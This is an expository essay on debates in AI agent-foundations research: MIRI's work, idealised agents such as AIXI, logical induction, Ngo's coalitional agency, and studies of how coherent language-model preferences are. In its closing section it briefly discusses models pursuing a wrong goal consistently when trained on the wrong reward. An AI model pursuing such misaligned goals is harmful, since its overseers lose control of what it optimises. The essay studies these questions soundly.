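One commenter disputed the definition of "precise", arguing that a theory should count as precise if people can tell how much accuracy they lose as they move between levels. Economists make more progress by assuming perfectly rational agents, which they know is wrong, than by using more realistic psychology whose errors they cannot quantify. This view is close to Filan's point about error bars, and it would let some theories that Shah called imprecise count towards C.

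Two other researchers answered Rice directly. One of them, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, said he was mainly working towards E and expected to find such a theory. He thought E was true, and that it was sufficient to make the case but not necessary. He later compared the kind of prediction he wanted to those of statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from first principles.

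Vanessa Kosoy thought E was too ambitious. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a theory would need to restrict the agent's design. Kosoy's hopes rested on C and D. The best outcome would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with either a proof that the algorithm meets the definition or evidence as solid as cryptographers have for their codes. Failing that, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue less formally that a practical one resembles it. As a last resort, they could develop enough theory to model every way in which alignment might fail. Kosoy wrote that a sane civilisation would not build AGI until it could achieve the best of these outcomes.

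Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about MIRI's because Kosoy's concern the system that people would eventually build. He had not changed his mind about C, so how close a theory was to being used apparently mattered to him at least as much as realism did.

Rice later reworked the map with David Manheim in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022). They added the condition that AI safety matters at all, and a weaker argument, called "incidental utility", that the research has some value without being the top priority. Someone can accept that argument and reject the rest of the map.

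### The two camps since 2024

MIRI has had no agent-foundations team since the end of June 2024, when the team left. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" because AI was advancing so quickly. By the end of 2020, MIRI had already given up hope in a separate line of research it began in 2017. Its main effort in 2024 was to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development.

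One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop funding the research that a pause was meant to allow. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI's stated reason was lack of time, a doubt Shah had raised in 2020, and it did not say that the theory was impossible or useless.

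MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its team had expected. Developers built those models, and much more capable ones since, without a theory of intelligence. This is strong evidence against the view that highly capable AI requires such a theory. It does not refute Demski, who had allowed for progress without one and whose claim was about aligning the resulting AI with confidence. A better test of that claim would be a highly capable system that people had good reason to trust on the basis of experiments alone. The failures of existing safety methods do not prove Demski right either, since a theory might do no better. But rapid progress leaves less time to find and use a theory, and Demski had been pessimistic about that from the start.

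Demski continued the work outside MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he described his main subject as "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as safety. The broader question is when one intelligence can trust another it cannot predict in detail. He also wanted to work more openly, because he thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed research by cutting it off from feedback.

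In a paper drafted in 2024, Demski treated self-modification as a special class of action with known and certain effects. His next paper, as he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), assumed that every action had some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is more realistic for an agent running on physical hardware.

MATS, a research mentoring programme, lists Abram Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE. On its page about him for applicants, he argues that a safety technique is "only as good as its safety argument", the same standard he set out in 2020. He wants more than experiments because an intelligent agent can deliberately break a pattern that has been reliable so far. He hopes to produce advice for engineers who build language models, and he tries to guess what that advice might be so that people can test ideas on systems like today's. If this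 succeeds, it will narrow the gap between theory and real systems that worried Shah.

Shah stayed in machine learning and by 2025 was leading work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. Vanessa Kosoy's forum profile lists jobs as research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, and doctoral research on the same subject at the Technion in Israel. CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is a small group that wants to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy sought money to hire its third researcher in the funding request *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but raised none.

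### Can the field do without experiments?

People who took little part in the original dispute have continued it. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends the field against the complaint that it does no experiments. Alex Altair, who works in the field, reads mathematics and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet, that building one to study would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models do not show the phenomenon Altair wants to understand. In Altair's view, researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, and need to find out what follows from them.

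Altair takes the theory of computation as his model, much of which people worked out before they had computers. *Agent foundations* also mentions the nuclear physicists who got reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. The physicists are a poor example, because they had already done years of laboratory measurements.

The longest critical reply came from an anonymous commenter who does not work on AI safety. The commenter pointed out that countless elegant sets of rules do not fit the world, and argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter also argued that researchers could test their theories now on humans and current AI models, both of which behave like agents in some ways and not in others. If a theory has no implications for either, the commenter saw no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AIs,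 which Soares himself expected to be a mess of interconnected parts with no clearly separate goal.

Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them. That answer only partly fits Turing machines, because Turing's theorems needed no experiment, though engineers later built computers and could see that the theory described them. If Altair is right that current AI does not show the phenomenon in question, agent foundations will have no comparable check until someone builds the dangerous agents it is meant to prepare for.

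## What ideal agents tell us about real AI systems

Ngo came to think that his 2018 post had conflated two questions. Replying to Demski's review in 2020, he preferred to frame the disagreement as being about how much researchers can learn about the AGIs they worry about from the limiting case, an agent with unbounded intelligence or computing power. Someone can expect a good theory of intelligence and still doubt that studying AIXI is the way to find it.

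### Perfect fitness

Ngo distinguished understanding how a thing functions from understanding its nature. People can learn how voltage, current and resistance depend on each other without knowing what electricity is. Once they know that it is a flow of electrons, they can also explain cases that are puzzling if they think only about circuits. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but Demski's review persuaded him that MIRI wanted to understand the nature of intelligence first.

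Ngo still objected to the method. MIRI seemed to be asking what happens as intelligence increases without limit, much as Einstein did with speed. Ngo doubted that this would have worked for evolution. A theorist before Darwin could have imagined organisms that live forever or have any number of children, but Ngo thought such cases make no sense even now that biologists have the theory. Fitness depends on an organism's surroundings, which unlimited descendants would soon use up or replace. So "perfect fitness" is a bad concept even though fitness is a good one, and Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" has the same defect.

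He admitted that Malthus, who reasoned about long-run population growth, might be a counterexample. The analogy also shows only that a concept can be useful without having a limit. Nobody has exactly defined a perfectly fit organism, but AIXI does have an exact definition, so the dispute is about whether that definition describes anything like intelligence.

### Logical induction and AIXItl

Demski, too, doubted that perfect rationality was well defined, and thought that agent foundations might overemphasize it. But he thought the field had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world, where an agent has limited time and memory.

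Demski's main example was logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016. The laws of probability require a Bayesian agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it believes. It cannot be unsure whether some distant digit of π is a 7, although a person who has not done the calculation would sensibly put the chance at 10%. Logical induction produces such estimates by simulating a market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a mathematical statement proves true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a polynomial running time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If it kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.2 for many different digits, a trader could sell those shares and gain about 0.1 on each on average, so the algorithm has to lower the price.

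In Demski's view, this changed rationality from a fixed standard that a reasoner approaches into a matter of how the reasoner improves. He conceded that the method still needs massive computing power.

Demski thought much less of AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it can prove never overestimate. This takes roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle, and even a 100-bit limit allows more than 10^30 programs. He compared it to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". AIXItl makes the brute-force search finite without showing how to reason under a limit, whereas making logical induction computable required solving a new problem.

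Ngo doubted that anyone would make much progress by starting from the ideal if the ideal was incoherent. He thought that if AIXI was not worth studying, AIXItl probably wasn't either, though he said he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski answered that Bayesian decision theory, which is even more idealised than AIXI, had already proved useful to statisticians and to anyone weighing a gamble.

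### Blockhead

Ngo made a fuller case later in 2020, in *Against strong bayesianism*. He argued against the philosophical view that Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that should shape how people think about less capable agents, but he did not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo's main example was Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of a single lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence. Yet nobody would study it to understand advanced AI, because it does nothing that resembles thinking. The table would also be enormous. If the machine received one bit per second, it would need more than 10^18 rows for the first minute, and more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe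 for the first five minutes.

Ngo thought an ideal Bayesian was misleading in the same way. A Solomonoff inductor, the predictor inside AIXI, simulates every logically possible universe. Real reasoners never do this, so Ngo saw no reason to expect studying the inductor to reveal much about thinking.

Ngo also doubted that the ideal helps people reason, and illustrated this with a dialogue. Alice, who is literal-minded, tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian. She considers every far-fetched hypothesis because the ideal does. She stops testing her ideas by making predictions because an ideal Bayesian can update just as well after seeing the evidence. Each time, Bob, a Bayesian, tells her to use common sense. Ngo concluded that Bob's advice relied mostly on common sense, and that each piece of Bayesian advice should be judged on its own merits. He still accepted some of it, including the idea that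 a probability depends on prior beliefs as well as evidence.

### Engines and games

One commenter compared the Solomonoff inductor to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. A good engine designer knows about the Carnot engine, even though thermodynamic equations don't improve a car by themselves. The Carnot engine's efficiency is 1 − C/H, where C and H are the temperatures of the cold and hot sides measured from absolute zero. With a hot side at 800 kelvin and a cold side at 300, the limit is 62.5%. An engineer whose engine reaches 40% at those temperatures knows how much improvement is still possible, and that a hotter hot side would raise the limit.

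This is a good answer to the claim that an ideal must resemble the real thing to be useful. Blockhead's behaviour could also serve as a standard, even though its internal workings could not be a model for a real system. But engineers can calculate the Carnot limit for a particular engine. Nobody can calculate how well AIXI would do at the tasks people give a language model, so we can't use AIXI in the same way to measure how much the language model could improve.

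Another commenter listed fields that rely on limits, such as thermodynamics, which treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles. Ngo accepted that reasoning from limits often works but saw no general rule for when it will. In computer science, for example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless in practice.

A commenter who studied conflict and cooperation between AI systems offered a third defence. Economists treat beliefs and preferences as a useful fiction, and the commenter would not have known where to start without them. Concepts such as costly signalling, in which an agent proves something about itself by making a sacrifice that an impostor would not make, are hard to state exactly without a formal model of what each side believes and wants. Ngo agreed that the concepts were indispensable but not that people had to state them so exactly.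 He compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Nevertheless, this defence was the closest to what later changed his mind.

### Ngo's change of view

In a 2024 essay explaining why he was not a Bayesian, Ngo argued that people reason mostly with models that are partly right, and that assigning each statement a probability of being simply true or false fails to capture this. In March 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he announced that he was himself looking for a mathematical theory of intelligent agency. He wanted it to be "scale-free", meaning it would apply equally to a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country.

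Ngo argued that expected utility theory keeps beliefs and goals apart, while real agents build both from the same concepts and revise both when the concepts change. He preferred active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a belief so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. But active inference did not describe conflict between goals inside one agent, so he proposed "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, each with subagents of its own.

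He illustrated the problem with Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get and want to merge into one agent. In standard theory, the merged agent maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice gets a share a of one cake and her weight is w, that average is:

$$w\,a + (1-w)(1-a) = (1-w) + (2w-1)\,a$$

The merged agent gives all the cake to Alice if w is above one half and to Bob if w is below it. At exactly one half, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided. Tossing a coin does not fit the theory either, because an expected utility maximiser never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. Ngo suggested that Alice and Bob instead agree on a procedure in which neither gains by cheating, such as "I cut, you choose". For a whole mind, he imagined prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values.

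One commenter called the example unfair. If Alice values every slice of cake equally, the commenter argued, she should be happy to let the cake go to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, since she would get more on average. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, maximizing the weighted average can still divide the cake between them. Ngo accepted this but pointed out that both would have a reason to lie about their costs, and the loser would have a reason to break the deal. Coalitional agency is therefore mainly a claim about agents that cannot verify each other's goals or promises. Another commenter worried that bargaining inside an agent would make it harder to show that its goals would stay the same, which matters for safety. Ngo called the work vague and tentative.

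When a reader asked why he now valued agent foundations, Ngo said he used to focus on how it applied "in the infinite-compute limit", which he still did not consider very relevant. He had become more optimistic about it as the study of idealised interactions between agents. He said logical induction was an example of both, but he had previously seen it only as the first. In a later comment, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread the post to say how close. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

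### The case for AIXI

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, challenged the new position in March 2025, after hearing Ngo at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Wyeth pointed out that many chess programs have no subagents, only a search and a fixed rule for scoring positions. A crude approximation of AIXI has learned a variety of simple games from scratch. Where subagents exist, Wyeth expected competition to turn them into parts of a single machine. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that work together so closely that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

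Ngo answered that coalitional agents and AIXI-like agents become the same "in the limit of optimality". The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it calculates so far ahead. An agent that plans less perfectly does better if a rule learned from experience can block a clever plan, even when the rule doesn't show what is wrong with the plan. Ngo thought AIXI would become relevant only for agents that could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he placed well beyond superintelligence. Wyeth suggested that coalitions might just be a way of approximating an ordinary agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo replied that nobody knows what that approximation would be, since the ideal agents in existing theory cannot learn new concepts.

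Neither persuaded the other. Wyeth continued to doubt coalitional agency but later reported being "increasingly convinced" that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence. One reason was that the usual guarantees for Bayesian agents require the true state of the world to be among their hypotheses, and an agent that is part of the world may never meet that condition.

### AIXI as part of its own world

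AIXI certainly does not meet it, because none of its computable hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. People had long said that AIXI would therefore fail as a model of an agent inside its world, but few had tried to prove this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, "joint AIXI". Ordinary AIXI predicts only what it will observe, given its actions. Joint AIXI treats actions and observations as one long sequence and looks for programs that explain both.

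Wyeth and Hutter's test was an environment that repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its next observation. Ordinary AIXI is guaranteed to learn this rule. Suppose it starts by giving the rule a weight of 1/1,000. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations can then never fall below 1/1,000. This probability at least halves each time the agent gives the next observation a probability of one half or less, so that can happen at most nine times. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some sequences of actions, the probability of the whole run falls to zero and the agent never becomes reliably sure of this simple rule.

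The result is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on an adversary choosing actions that no computer program could generate. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter left open whether it would do badly in practice. They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. With it, the agent eventually learns any environment that involves no chance, whatever actions the adversary picks.

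Wyeth and Hutter thought more highly of "reflective AIXI", which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. It relies on an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device, and that answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. This lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses. A computer can approximate the agent increasingly well over time, but the agent still has no limit on its computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

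*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device to build agents that predict their own actions and their surroundings. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting yields more whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The paper also proves that a preference for simple hypotheses favours worlds that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several agents. This is close to the study of idealised interactions that Ngo came to value, though it still takes place in the limit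 that he rejects.

### Do more capable models look more like ideal agents?

If ideal agents are a good guide to advanced AI, models should resemble them more as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that in one respect they do. They gave 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the choice between x and y depends on the gap between their average utilities, relative to how much those utilities vary:

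$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here m is an outcome's average utility and v is its variance. The probability of choosing x is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, then z is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the larger models better, and they were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

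Another of their results fits the ideal less well. The larger a model was, the better a hyperbolic curve described how it valued delayed money. People who discount this way change their minds as time passes, which an agent with fixed goals should not do. For example, someone who divides a sum by one plus the number of months' delay will take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, because the delayed sum is worth only $750 to them. If both payments are a year further off, they prefer the $1,500, but when the year is up they switch to the $1,000.

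The study's main weakness is that it relies mostly on stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent when it is really inconsistent. Later work supports the basic finding but casts doubt on how much these preferences affect behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used choices between real-world tasks and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, though it cites another study that found only moderate coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but its main result is a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM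 Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They split its error into two parts:

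$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The experiments usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and covered science, programming and AI safety.

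Incoherence increased with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the increase. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were much more incoherent and about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. Larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

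Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure, incoherence, only partly supports this, because it is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model fails. If a model passes a programming task's only test in 90% of attempts, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance 0.09, so incoherence is 90%. With one test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that never passes scores zero, and a high score can belong to a reliable model that occasionally fails. The tasks also had clear right answers and gave the models little reason to pursue anything else. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

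The two studies can both be right, because a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still act erratically over a long task. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and averaged over many of them, which removes most of the random variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often cannot average in this way, because it cannot undo its first attempt. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested whether a model updates its beliefs as a Bayesian agent would. The studies support using a utility function to summarise what a capable model tends to choose, but they give much less reason to expect that it will pursue those choices as single-mindedly as AIXI would.
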